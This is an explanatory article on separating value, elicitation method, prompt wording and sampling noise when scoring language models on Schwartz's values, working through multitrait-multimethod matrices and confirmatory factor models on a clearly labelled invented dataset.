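# Separating value, elicitation method, wording and sampling noise in language model value data: factor models and generalizability theory

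## What has to be separated in a language model's answers about values?

A language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers who want to know which values a language model prioritizes, such as security or success, usually ask it questions and turn the answers into scores. Each score depends on four things: the value the question is about, the elicitation method (such as a rating scale or a choice between two options), the exact wording of the prompt, and chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently when asked again. If one model scores higher on security than another, any of the four may be the reason.

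Psychologists faced the same problem with people long ago and developed two families of statistical methods to deal with it: multitrait-multimethod factor models and generalizability theory. Both estimate how much of the variance in a set of scores, the usual measure of their spread, comes from each source.

### One answer to one item

Many studies of language models borrow their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) briefly outlines his theory, in which values are the broad goals people need in order to survive and live together. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Three are enough for a worked example. Security is the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself. Benevolence is care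 for the people one deals with often. Achievement is personal success, shown through competence that others recognise. Benevolence and achievement conflict in the theory because benevolence serves other people's interests and achievement serves one's own.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values indirectly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and the respondent reports how similar that person is to them. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) proposed a 21-item version for the European Social Survey. One of its security items begins "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings" and adds that he avoids danger. Suppose a language model reads this item and answers 5 on a six-point scale, where 6 means "very much like me".

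A researcher could also measure the same value in the language model in other ways. She could show it two portraits, one of a man who wants safety and one of a man who wants to impress people, and ask which is more like it. Or she could have it advise a user who is considering a well-paid job in a dangerous city, then ask a judge to rate how much weight the advice gives to safety. A 5 on the rating scale does not guarantee that the model will choose the safety portrait or give cautious advice. One reason is that a respondent can rate everything highly but has to choose between the portraits. This is a known problem with people too, and Schwartz advises researchers to correct for it by centring each person's answers on that person's average.

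A rating scale can stay the same while its presentation changes. For example, the options can be listed from highest to lowest, or labelled A to F instead of 1 to 6. Most people would give the same answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, made changes of this sort to questions from the World Values Survey. They measured each answer by the probability of the option's label, by the probability of the whole option text, and by the text the language model wrote. The answers shifted a good deal under all three methods. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes a starker case in which Oh and Demberg relabelled two options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed.

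Finally, a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces are drawn. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest piece, so repeated answers barely differ. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gave the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to language models at temperature 0.7 and ran each prompt 100 times. With far fewer runs, a researcher can miss less likely answers. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. Setting the temperature to zero nearly eliminates this noise, but Lin warns that it may also be the setting least like ordinary use.

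### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score would be if the measurement were repeated. Validity is whether the score reflects the attribute the researcher has in mind. Lin describes three forms of reliability, which roughly match the changes above. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a prompt that have the same meaning. Internal consistency is agreement between several items about one value, so that a language model that scores high on one security item also scores high on another.

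Low reliability limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate, because random error weakens every correlation. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) A score's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In Lin's example, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 even with a perfectly measured criterion.

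High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. A language model may give the same answer every time because it has learned a common association from its training text, in which case the score is reproducible but still an inaccurate measure of the attribute. Lin adds a more basic requirement from Borsboom and colleagues, that the attribute must exist in the respondent and that changes in it must cause changes in the score. Agreement among questionnaires cannot establish this by itself.

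In people, Schwartz's scales are only moderately consistent. Internal consistency averages 0.57 across the ten values in the 21-item version and 0.64 in the 40-item version, which is unsurprising because most values have only two to a handful of items. The scores still relate to people's other characteristics as the theory predicts. In a German sample of 395 people, for example, the priority given to conformity correlated 0.54 with a measure of authoritarian belief.

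Language models may instead give consistent scores whose meaning is doubtful. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of ranking Schwartz's ten values in eight language models. The first uses the models' answers to questionnaires. The second uses the probability each model assigns to several prewritten replies to real user queries, where human raters had linked the replies to particular values. Rankings from the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other, but the rankings from reply probabilities correlated only 0.31 and 0.28 with those from the two questionnaires.

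The individual items showed the same pattern. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item belonged to explained about 53% of the variance in a language model's item scores, against 23% expected by chance. For the reply probabilities, it explained no more than chance. Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire items reveal what they measure, so they rewrote them to be less obvious. The share of variance explained fell from about 53% to 43%, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = .078). A parallel experiment on a personality questionnaire found a much clearer drop.

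Song and colleagues checked with people whether the prewritten replies measure Schwartz's values, and the questionnaire did predict which replies a person would identify with. Their second method is still limited because it uses a single collection of replies and does not examine what a language model writes freely. But the 0.74 would have looked reassuring on its own, even though it only measures agreement between two versions of the same questionnaire.

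### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) made this point about tests of people in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, one of psychology's best-known methods papers. They defined reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. Because methods can be more or less independent, they saw reliability and validity as regions on a continuum. They also argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", because a score always reflects both the content being measured and the method used to measure it. With only one method, nobody can separate the effect of the content from the effect of the method.

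Their remedy was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. Courtesy as rated by classmates correlated 0.74 with honesty as rated by classmates, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The full table suggests that classmates who think well of a child rate that child highly on everything. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded instead that courteous children are honest.

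Applied to values, the matrix holds three kinds of correlation, and Campbell and Fiske's four criteria compare them:

1. Scores for the same value by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. This is convergent validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different values measured by different methods, which have neither value nor method in common.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different values measured by the same method. If they are not, sharing a method makes two scores as similar as sharing a value does.
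4. The values should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are involved.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, which is whether measures of different values are distinct. The third criterion is the hardest to meet, and Campbell and Fiske found that published tests seldom met it.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to personality traits in language models that play assigned characters. The average correlation for the same trait across methods was 0.73. In two further datasets it was 0.69 and 0.61, and 75% and 63% of the individual tests, respectively, met all three of the criteria the study used. Respectfulness never failed in either dataset, but creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were often hard to tell from other traits, a problem that a high average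 correlation for the same trait can obscure.

The choice of methods matters at least as much. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix of correlations between a new self-report questionnaire and an established one, with 25 language models as the respondents. The two methods are similar, so agreement between them is nearer the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. The study also compared questionnaire scores with human ratings of the models' behaviour, which is a more demanding test. It relied mainly on human raters because language models used as judges might share biases with the models they judge.

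### A constructed example

A small invented dataset makes the problem concrete, and the statistical theory is easier to follow on it than on real data. Imagine that researchers score a large number of language models on security, benevolence and achievement by three methods. The first is a rating scale. The second is a forced choice, in which each portrait competes with portraits of Schwartz's seven other values, so that a gain for security is not automatically a loss for benevolence. The third is free text that a judge scores. Every language model then has nine scores, and each correlation is computed across the language models. (The rank correlations of Song and colleagues ran across ten values within a single language model, which is a different question.)

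These numbers are made up and tidier than real ones would be. Scores for the same value by different methods correlate at 0.41, scores for different values by the same method at 0.358, and scores that share neither at 0.158. The table shows the correlations for two of the methods, and those for free text follow the same pattern.

| | Security, rating | Benevolence, rating | Achievement, rating | Security, choice | Benevolence, choice | Achievement, choice |
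|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, rating | – | | | | | |
| Benevolence, rating | 0.358 | – | | | | |
| Achievement, rating | 0.358 | 0.358 | – | | | |
| Security, choice | **0.41** | 0.158 | 0.158 | – | | |
| Benevolence, choice | 0.158 | **0.41** | 0.158 | 0.358 | – | |
| Achievement, choice | 0.158 | 0.158 | **0.41** | 0.358 | 0.358 | – |

The invented scores pass all four criteria. Scores for the same value from different methods converge, with a correlation of 0.41, well above the 0.158 for scores that share neither value nor method. The pattern among the values is identical everywhere because the example is built that way. But 0.41 is only slightly above 0.358, the correlation between different values measured by the same method. A researcher who used only rating scales could easily mistake that 0.358 for a real link between, say, security and benevolence.

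It is tempting to go further and read 0.41 as the share of variance that comes from values. The correlations do not support that. Suppose each score, scaled to a variance of 1, is the sum of a value part, a method part and a remainder, none of them correlated with the others. Write V and M for the shares of variance from value and method. Different values may overlap, and so may different methods; write a for what two values have in common and b for what two methods have in common. Then:

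- same value, different method: V + b = 0.41
- different value, same method: M + a = 0.358
- different value, different method: a + b = 0.158

There are four unknowns and only three equations. If the methods have nothing in common (b = 0), value accounts for 41% of the variance and method for 20%. If the values have nothing in common (a = 0), value accounts for about 25% and method for about 36%. Both solutions fit the matrix perfectly, but value is the larger source in the first and method in the second. Campbell and Fiske knew of this ambiguity and thought that in practice one could perhaps hope only for "relative validity", meaning evidence of something specific to a trait beyond what the methods share.

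A common shortcut avoids the choice by subtracting one average correlation from another. Schmitt and Stults illustrate it in *Methodology Review* with job-performance ratings from five raters on four dimensions. The correlations averaged 0.52 for different dimensions with the same rater and 0.29 when both dimension and rater differed, so the shortcut attributes the difference, 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23, to the rater. It attributes the 0.29 to a general factor behind all the scores, and it assumes that the separate trait and method factors are independent of one another and equally strong. These are substantial assumptions that the correlations alone cannot confirm.

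Unequal reliability can also distort the comparisons. For example, ratings might have a reliability of 0.9 and judged free text only 0.5. If error-free scores would correlate 0.60 for the same value across these two methods, and 0.40 for different values within the rating scale, the observed correlations would be about 0.40 and 0.36. The gap nearly disappears, which makes the method seem to affect scores more than it does. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise the criteria, list this mixing of error into the observed correlations among the main weaknesses of the original approach, along with the lack of formal significance tests. Such tests would matter here because, with 25 language models, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.69, so a difference between 0.41 and 0.358 could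 easily be due to chance.

In the example, adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives V + M = 0.61 whatever the overlap, which leaves a remainder of 0.39. That remainder includes the effects of wording, repeated sampling and anything specific to one value under one method, and a table with a single score per cell cannot separate them. Factor models address the split between value and method by adding assumptions about its structure. Separating the parts of the remainder requires more data, with several wordings and several samples for every score, and generalizability theory handles this kind of design.

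## How does a confirmatory factor model separate value, method and error?

The invented matrix gave three equations for four unknowns, so it allowed two opposite readings. A confirmatory factor model adds structure because the researcher starts with a claim about what produces each score. She then works out which correlations would follow from that claim and compares them with the correlations in her data.

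### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose some language models give security a higher priority than others do, and this raises both their ratings of the security portrait and the caution in their advice. The two scores will then correlate across language models even though neither affects the other.

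A loading is the weight of a factor in a score. If scores and factors all have a variance of 1, a loading of 0.6 means that a respondent one standard deviation higher on the factor scores 0.6 standard deviations higher on average. The factor accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in that score. Two scores that both load 0.6 on the same factor, and have nothing else in common, correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

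In exploratory factor analysis, every score may load on every factor. The result is not unique, because an analyst can combine the factors into new ones that reproduce the correlations equally well. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which scores load on which factors and sets all other loadings to zero. Schmitt and Stults think this suits the multitrait-multimethod design better, because a researcher who measures the same traits by several methods already has a structure in mind and wants to test it.

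*Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives a small example using data from 649 people on four vocabulary tests. Tests W and X are short and have generous time limits, while Y and Z are long and put people under time pressure. In the factor model, W and X load on one factor and Y and Z on another, and the question is how strongly the two factors correlate.

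The covariances in the manual correspond to a correlation of 0.67 between W and X, 0.76 between Y and Z, and 0.62 to 0.65 between tests from different pairs. If the factor model is right, the product of the W–Y and X–Z correlations contains each test's loading once and the correlation between the factors twice, while the product of the W–X and Y–Z correlations contains only the four loadings. Dividing the first product by the second therefore gives the square of the factor correlation, and taking the square root gives a factor correlation of 0.892. The W–Z and X–Y correlations would serve just as well as W–Y and X–Z, and they give 0.905.

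If the factor model were exactly right, the two routes would give the same number except for chance. Fitting the factor model finds a compromise between them, here about 0.90, and the remaining disagreement is evidence about whether the factor model is right. Larger factor models work the same way, with many more routes to each number.

### The equation for one score

The CT-CM model (for "correlated traits, correlated methods") gives every score one trait factor and one method factor:

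score = intercept + trait loading × trait factor + method loading × method factor + error

In the worked example, the trait loadings are all 0.6 and the method loadings are all 0.5. The security score from the rating scale is an intercept, plus 0.6 times the security factor, plus 0.5 times the rating-scale factor, plus error. Each of the nine scores has an equation of this form, and the equations share six factors, with one trait factor for each of the three values and one method factor for each of the three methods. The trait factors correlate with one another at 0.3, and the method factors at 0.2.

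A language model that is one standard deviation above average on both the security factor and the rating-scale factor will score about 1.1 standard deviations above average on the security rating. A second model that is average on the security factor but 2.2 standard deviations above average on the rating-scale factor, perhaps because it agrees with almost any portrait, will get about the same score. The other eight scores can help distinguish the two, because the second model will also give high ratings to benevolence and achievement and will not favour security in forced choices.

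The name "method factor" is a little misleading because, as Maul (2013) points out in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, a method factor varies over respondents and not over methods. It represents a characteristic of the respondents that matters only when a researcher uses that method, such as agreeableness towards rating scales. If a rating scale raised every language model's security score by one point, the intercept would rise by one point and the method factor would not change. The method factor can therefore explain a small share of the variance even when average scores differ greatly between methods. Maul also notes that trait and method factors have the same mathematical form. Only the pattern of loadings distinguishes them, so the researcher has to justify the labels.

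### What the equation takes for granted

The equation is linear and additive, so a one-step increase in the priority for security changes a score by the same amount at any starting level, and sharing a method adds the same amount to the correlation between any two values. Either assumption may be wrong. Schmitt and Stults describe work by Campbell and O'Connell on tests of people in which sharing a method strengthened correlations between traits that were already related but left unrelated traits uncorrelated. Methods seemed to multiply those correlations rather than add to them, and an additive equation will misdescribe such data.

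The trait factors also have to be uncorrelated with the method factors. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh quotes Jöreskog's justification that this is true by definition, because a method factor is what remains after the trait factors are accounted for. The restriction also lets the variance of a score be divided into separate trait, method and error components, and without it the estimates are rarely stable.

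Hintz, Geiser and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models*, argue that researchers usually impose the restriction that traits and methods are uncorrelated for statistical convenience, and that it can easily be false. Other children may find it harder to judge a withdrawn child than an outgoing one, for instance, so their ratings would differ more from the child's own report at low levels of extraversion. The relation between trait and method may also be curved. Parents and teachers might agree about children with very few or very many symptoms of an attention disorder but disagree about those in between. The same could happen with language models if those with an extreme priority for security show it under every method and those with a moderate priority do not.

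The errors must be independent of the factors and of one another, so that any two scores are independent once the factors are held fixed. Using the same scenario about a dangerous city in both the forced choices and the free-text prompts could break this assumption.

Respondents must be independent too. The statistics below treat each language model as a separate piece of evidence, but three versions of one system probably provide less evidence than three unrelated systems.

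The usual estimation method also assumes that scores are continuous and normally distributed. A single answer on a six-point scale is neither, so, as Maul explains, researchers nearly always sum or average several items before fitting the CT-CM model.

### From loadings to correlations

Given these assumptions, you can calculate the correlation between two scores by hand, using a rule called path tracing. You multiply the numbers along each route that connects the two scores through the factors, then add up the products. The CT-CM model has at most two such routes, one through the values and one through the methods.

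| Pair of scores | Route through values | Route through methods | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value, different method | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Different value, same method | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.358 |
| Different value, different method | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.158 |

These are the three correlations in the invented matrix. The variance of each score divides similarly. The value accounts for 0.6² = 36%, the method for 0.5² = 25%, and the remaining 39% is the uniqueness, which no factor explains.

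Estimating loadings from correlations is harder than calculating correlations from loadings. When the loadings are all as equal as they are here, the invented matrix remains ambiguous. Real loadings usually differ between scores, which gives the software more information for estimating them, though not always enough.

Schmitt and Stults give a real example of uneven loadings from a 1971 study by Kothandapani, which measured feelings, beliefs and intended behaviour towards churches with four kinds of attitude scale. For one score, the trait accounted for about 50% of the variance, the method for only 3%, and the uniqueness for nearly all the rest. The factor model predicted a correlation of 0.66 between this score and another measure of the same trait, with 0.646 coming through the trait and 0.014 through the methods. The observed correlation was 0.58, so the model overestimated it by 0.08.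 Self-ratings in the same study depended heavily on their method factor. An average over the whole matrix, like the subtraction shortcut, would have hidden this difference between scores.

### Counting, fitting and judging the fit

Whether data can contradict a factor model depends partly on how many numbers there are to explain and how many the factor model is free to choose. Nine scores have 9 × 10 / 2 = 45 variances and covariances. The CT-CM model has these free parameters:

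- 9 trait loadings and 9 method loadings
- 3 correlations among the trait factors and 3 among the method factors
- 9 uniquenesses

That makes 33 parameters to estimate from 45 observed variances and covariances, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom. The factor variances are not counted because factors have no natural unit, so the researcher sets their variances to 1. The intercepts do not change the degrees of freedom because they simply match the nine averages. Letting each trait factor correlate with each method factor would add nine parameters and leave only three degrees of freedom.

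Software usually estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood. It tries a set of parameter values, computes the covariances they imply, and adjusts the values until the observed data are as probable as possible. The remaining discrepancy, multiplied by the number of respondents minus one, is the chi-square statistic. If the factor model is correct and the sample is reasonably large, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom. A much larger chi-square is evidence against the model.

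Chi-square grows with the sample, however. Marsh argues that every such factor model is only an approximation, so with enough respondents the test will reject all of them. Researchers therefore also report fit indices, which describe how large the misfit is. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, gives formulas for the two most common:

- CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of the null model − df of the null model)
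- RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² is chi-square, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of respondents. The null model is a deliberately poor baseline that assumes no scores correlate. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the null model's misfit the proposed factor model removes, so 1 is best. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so 0 is best. Kenny considers a CFI above 0.95 good and one between 0.90 and 0.95 marginal, and an RMSEA of 0.05 good and 0.08 mediocre.

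These conventions can mislead in a small factor model. In Kenny's example, a chi-square of 2.098 with one degree of freedom and 70 respondents is not statistically significant, yet the RMSEA is 0.126, which looks poor. A factor model can also fit well and still contain impossible or meaningless estimates, so good fit alone proves little. Marsh complains that researchers who run such studies pay too much attention to fit and too little to whether the estimates make sense. In three datasets he reanalysed, some of the supposed method factors appeared to contain trait variance.

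### Removing factors to test what they contribute

A more informative use of chi-square is to compare two factor models when one is a restricted version of the other. The restricted version always fits at least slightly worse, and the increase in chi-square shows whether the restriction matters. Schmitt and Stults recommend a scheme that Widaman published in 1985, which turns Campbell and Fiske's criteria into comparisons of this sort. With three values and three methods, the main ones are:

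- Remove the trait factors. This drops nine loadings and three correlations, so the test has 12 degrees of freedom. If the fit gets much worse, scores for the same value have something in common that methods do not explain, which is evidence of convergent validity.
- Set the correlations among the trait factors to 1. This test has 3 degrees of freedom. If the fit gets much worse, the values are not all the same thing under different names, which is evidence of discriminant validity.
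- Remove the method factors, again with 12 degrees of freedom. If the fit gets much worse, there are method effects.

The invented matrix shows how this works. Suppose that 200 independent language models happened to produce exactly those correlations. The maximum likelihood results, rounded, would be:

| Factor model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlations (null) | 470 | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |
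| Method factors only | 166 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Trait factors only | 124 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| CT-CM | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The CT-CM model fits perfectly because the numbers were generated from it; a real sample would give a chi-square of around 12 by chance. Removing the trait factors raises chi-square by 166, and removing the method factors raises it by 124. An increase of about 21 would be significant at the 5% level, so both kinds of factor are necessary.

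With 25 language models and the same correlations, the increases would be only about 20 and 15. Neither would be significant, even though value and method together account for 61% of the variance in every score. (Chi-square is also less trustworthy in a sample that small.)

The table does not show whether trait factors or method factors matter more. Neither the trait-only model nor the method-only model is a restricted version of the other, so the chi-square difference test does not apply to them, as Marsh points out. The loss of fit from removing factors also does not measure their share of the variance, because the remaining factors can absorb part of what the removed ones explained. For example, removing the trait factors raises the correlation among the method factors from 0.2 to about 0.68.

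The test of discriminant validity is weak. Two values that correlate at 0.9 could pass it in a large sample, though few people would call them distinct. Schmitt and Stults remark that most researchers care more about how strongly traits correlate than about whether the correlation differs from 0 or 1. Schwartz's theory makes a more specific prediction, that benevolence and achievement conflict, so a factor correlation of 0.3 between them would be puzzling even if it were significantly below 1.

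### What is in the unexplained 39%?

With one wording and one sample per score, the uniqueness combines the effects of wording and chance with reactions specific to one combination of value and method. For example, a language model trained to be careful about physical danger might give cautious advice without rating security highly. The uniqueness therefore isn't necessarily random error, and a language model with no randomness in its answers could still have a uniqueness of 39%.

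Several wordings for each combination can separate some of this, provided the researcher keeps their scores apart instead of averaging them. Each combination of value and method, often called a cell, then gets a factor of its own, and the wordings are its indicators. Hintz and colleagues write the equation as:

score on one wording = intercept + loading × cell factor + error

The cell factor represents what the wordings in a cell have in common. Correlations between cell factors therefore exclude noise specific to single wordings, which deals with the problem of unequal reliability in Campbell and Fiske's original matrix. Three wordings in each of nine cells give 27 scores, with 378 variances and covariances. The factor model needs 90 parameters (27 loadings, 27 error variances and 36 correlations among the cell factors). This leaves 288 degrees of freedom, so there are far more ways for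 the data to contradict the model.

Suppose, in the same example, that two wordings of the same question correlate at 0.76. Value and method account for 0.61 of that, so the other 0.15 must be specific to the cell. The 39% of each score's variance not due to value or method therefore splits into this 15% and a further 24% that depends on the single wording and the single sample. The cell factor excludes that 24%. Value accounts for about 47% of the factor's variance, method for 33% and the specific part for 20%. Excluding the 24% also raises the correlation between methods for the same value from 0.41 to 0.54, and the correlation between values within a method from 0.358 to 0.47.

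A researcher can then add trait and method factors on top of the cell factors, or stop at the cell factors, as Marsh and colleagues do. They apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria, with significance tests, to the corrected correlations, partly because the CT-CM model so often fails to give usable estimates. Their demonstration uses 18,047 school students and five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five subjects, which makes 25 cell factors. *Unveiling the Dark* takes the same approach with three personality traits measured by two questionnaires, which makes six factors, and uses the individual items as indicators. Marsh and colleagues say that designs with several indicators per cell are important but still underused.

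If each wording gets only one sample, the 24% still mixes the effect of wording with chance, and the researcher needs repeated samples of each prompt to tell them apart. The way people usually vary prompts can also make errors correlated. Suppose the second wording of every rating question lists the options in reverse order. A language model that tends to pick the first option will then have unusual scores on that wording for security, benevolence and achievement alike, so the errors are no longer independent. The factor model would need an extra factor for the reversed order, or correlations among the errors of the scores that use it. Otherwise it will count some of the effect of wording as an effect of method.

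## Why can the factor model's answer be ambiguous, and what do its variants change?

In the CT-CM model's loadings, the values account for 36% of the variance and the methods for 25%. These loadings reproduce the invented matrix perfectly, but so do the two opposite readings in the first and last rows of this table, which the matrix's three equations also allow.

| Share from value | Share from method | Correlation between values | Correlation between methods |
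|---|---|---|---|
| 25.2% | 35.8% | 0 | 0.441 |
| 36% | 25% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 41% | 20% | 0.385 | 0 |

A continuous range of combinations in between fits equally well. The middle row generated the data, but nobody could discover that from the data.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Two scores that share neither a value nor a method still correlate at 0.158, so 15.8% of the variance in each score is common to all nine scores. Sharing a value adds 25.2 percentage points to the variance two scores have in common (0.41 − 0.158), and sharing a method adds 20 (0.358 − 0.158).

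A language model that is high on the common part scores a little high on everything. This could be because it gives security, benevolence and achievement a similarly high priority, in which case the values correlate, or because it reacts similarly to rating scales, forced choices and requests for advice, in which case the methods correlate. The CT-CM model has no separate factor for the common part, so fitting it means dividing the 15.8% between values and methods, and every division fits when the loadings are equal.

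Knowing the correlation between values from another source could resolve the ambiguity. In the example, the value share equals 0.252 / (1 − the correlation between values), so a researcher who already knew that correlation to be 0.3 could calculate the 36% share. Theory might also help, since Schwartz predicts that some values conflict. If the three values correlated at −0.2, the value share would be only 21%. If negative correlations are allowed, any value share from about 17% to 48% fits the matrix.

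A factor model is "identified" if only one set of parameter values could have produced a given set of covariances. An identified model must have fewer parameters than covariances, but having fewer does not guarantee that it is identified. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, says the CT-CM model is not identified if the loadings on each factor are all equal or if two of the factors are not distinct from each other. He credits the equal-loadings result to Wothke (1984) and, for models in which traits and methods also correlate, to Kenny and Kashy (1992). Real data never meet either condition exactly, but Kenny thinks they usually come close to one of them.

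The matrix of loadings shows the same problem in another way. It has nine rows, one per score, and six columns, one per factor. In every row, the three trait columns add up to 0.6 and the three method columns add up to 0.5, so any column can be calculated from the other five. Such a matrix has deficient rank. Grayson and Marsh (1994), in *Identification with Deficient Rank Loading Matrices in Confirmatory Factor-Analysis*, proved that some multitrait-multimethod factor models are not identified when this happens, while at least one other is. In the example, forbidding correlations between methods is enough to identify the model, because only the last row of the table then qualifies. *A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models* gives general conditions for identification, with Python code that researchers can adapt to their own factor models.

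With real data the loadings will differ a little, if only by chance, and the software will usually report a single best solution. But solutions with very different shares may fit almost equally well, and sampling noise then determines which one the software reports. This can be worse than an obvious failure because the ambiguity is harder to see. Very large standard errors are often the only warning.

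### Impossible estimates

Sometimes the warning is an impossible estimate. When security alone is measured by three methods that have nothing else in common, the squared loading of the rating scale is the product of its correlations with the other two methods, divided by the correlation between those two. In the example that is 0.41 × 0.41 / 0.41 = 0.41. If forced choice and free text correlate at only 0.15 in the sample, the squared loading becomes 0.41 × 0.41 / 0.15 = 1.12. The trait would then explain 112% of the rating scale's variance, and the uniqueness would be −0.12. With 25 language models, a true correlation of 0.41 would come out at 0.15 or lower in roughly one sample in ten.

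Psychometricians call a negative variance a Heywood case. Marsh treats it as one symptom of a poorly defined solution, along with correlations above 1, enormous standard errors and failure to converge, meaning the software keeps adjusting its estimates without settling on any. He had convergence problems with a CT-CM model that also let traits correlate with methods. The software needed more than 500 rounds of adjustment to find the right values from the exact covariances of a simulated population, and with samples from that population it had still found no solution after more than 1,000 rounds.

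These failures are more common when samples are small, when each factor has few scores, when the scores correlate highly, and when the factor model is wrong. A design with three traits and three methods has only nine scores from which to infer six factors, while one with six traits and six methods has 36 scores for 12 factors. Kenny also expects less trouble with five or more traits or methods, so using all ten of Schwartz's values should help. However, if the loadings were exactly equal, the shares would be ambiguous no matter how many values were used.

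Attempts to fit the CT-CM model usually run into problems. Marsh reports that Wothke fitted it to 21 published matrices and got a poorly defined solution every time. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* describes problems in 17 of 18 published matrices. In its simulations, a trivial mistake about one parameter was enough to prevent convergence.

Estimating the square root of each uniqueness prevents negative estimates, because the uniqueness is then a square. Marsh tried this on data from 189 people about their attitudes to the church, and most of the troublesome factor models then gave uniquenesses close to zero with extremely large standard errors. Correlations above 1 remained, because the method does not constrain them. Marsh cites Jöreskog's view that an estimate at the edge of the possible range, like one outside it, means that the factor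 model is wrong or the sample is too small.

The shares can mislead even when no estimate looks impossible. In another of Marsh's datasets, six teachers rated 139 student essays on six qualities, such as organisation and word usage. The method loadings in the CT-CM solution were much larger than the trait loadings, which seemed to mean that the ratings depended more on the teachers than on the essays. But when Marsh added an outside measure, the students' writing performance at school, it correlated between 0.56 and 0.68 with the method factors and only between 0.14 and 0.30 with the trait factors.

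That makes no sense if the method factors are the teachers' biases, especially as the teachers did not know the students. A better explanation is that each method factor was one teacher's overall impression of an essay's quality, and the teachers agreed. In the terms of the invented example, the model had assigned the common part to the method factors. Researchers could run the same check on language models, for instance by adding a record of how often each model recommends the safer option to real users.

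### Correlated uniquenesses instead of method factors

Because of these problems, Marsh recommends including the CT-CU model (for "correlated uniqueness") in every such analysis. It keeps the trait factors but replaces the method factors with a structure that allows the uniquenesses of scores sharing a method to correlate. In the example it has 30 parameters: 9 trait loadings, 3 correlations between traits, 9 uniquenesses and 9 correlations between uniquenesses (3 per method). That leaves 15 degrees of freedom.

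The estimates for the invented matrix follow in three steps:

1. Only the trait factor connects scores for the same value from different methods. Their correlation of 0.41 is therefore the squared loading, and the value share is 41%.
2. Scores for different values from different methods correlate at 0.158, which must equal 0.41 times the correlation between the values. That correlation is 0.385.
3. Scores for different values from the same method correlate at 0.358. The trait factors account for 0.158 of this, and the other 0.20 is uniqueness that the two scores share.

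The model fits perfectly and none of its estimates is impossible, but they match the last row of the table, not the row that generated the data. They overstate the value share by 5 percentage points and the correlation between values by 0.085. The 5 points are the 0.05 that path tracing attributed to the correlation between methods. In the CT-CU model, different methods can be connected only through the values, so everything the methods have in common is attributed to the values.

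This is the main objection to the CT-CU model, and Lance, Noble and Scullen argued it in a 2002 critique. The error could be much larger with language models, because some of the usual methods resemble each other. A language model trained to present itself as caring may do so on both rating scales and forced choices. If the methods in the example correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.2, and nothing else changed, the CT-CU model would estimate the value share at 51% instead of the true 36%, and the correlation between values at about 0.51 instead of the true 0.3.

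Kenny also objects that without method factors, a researcher cannot divide a score's variance into trait, method and error, because the uniqueness contains both method and error. The average covariance between uniquenesses is only a rough guide to how strong the method effects are.

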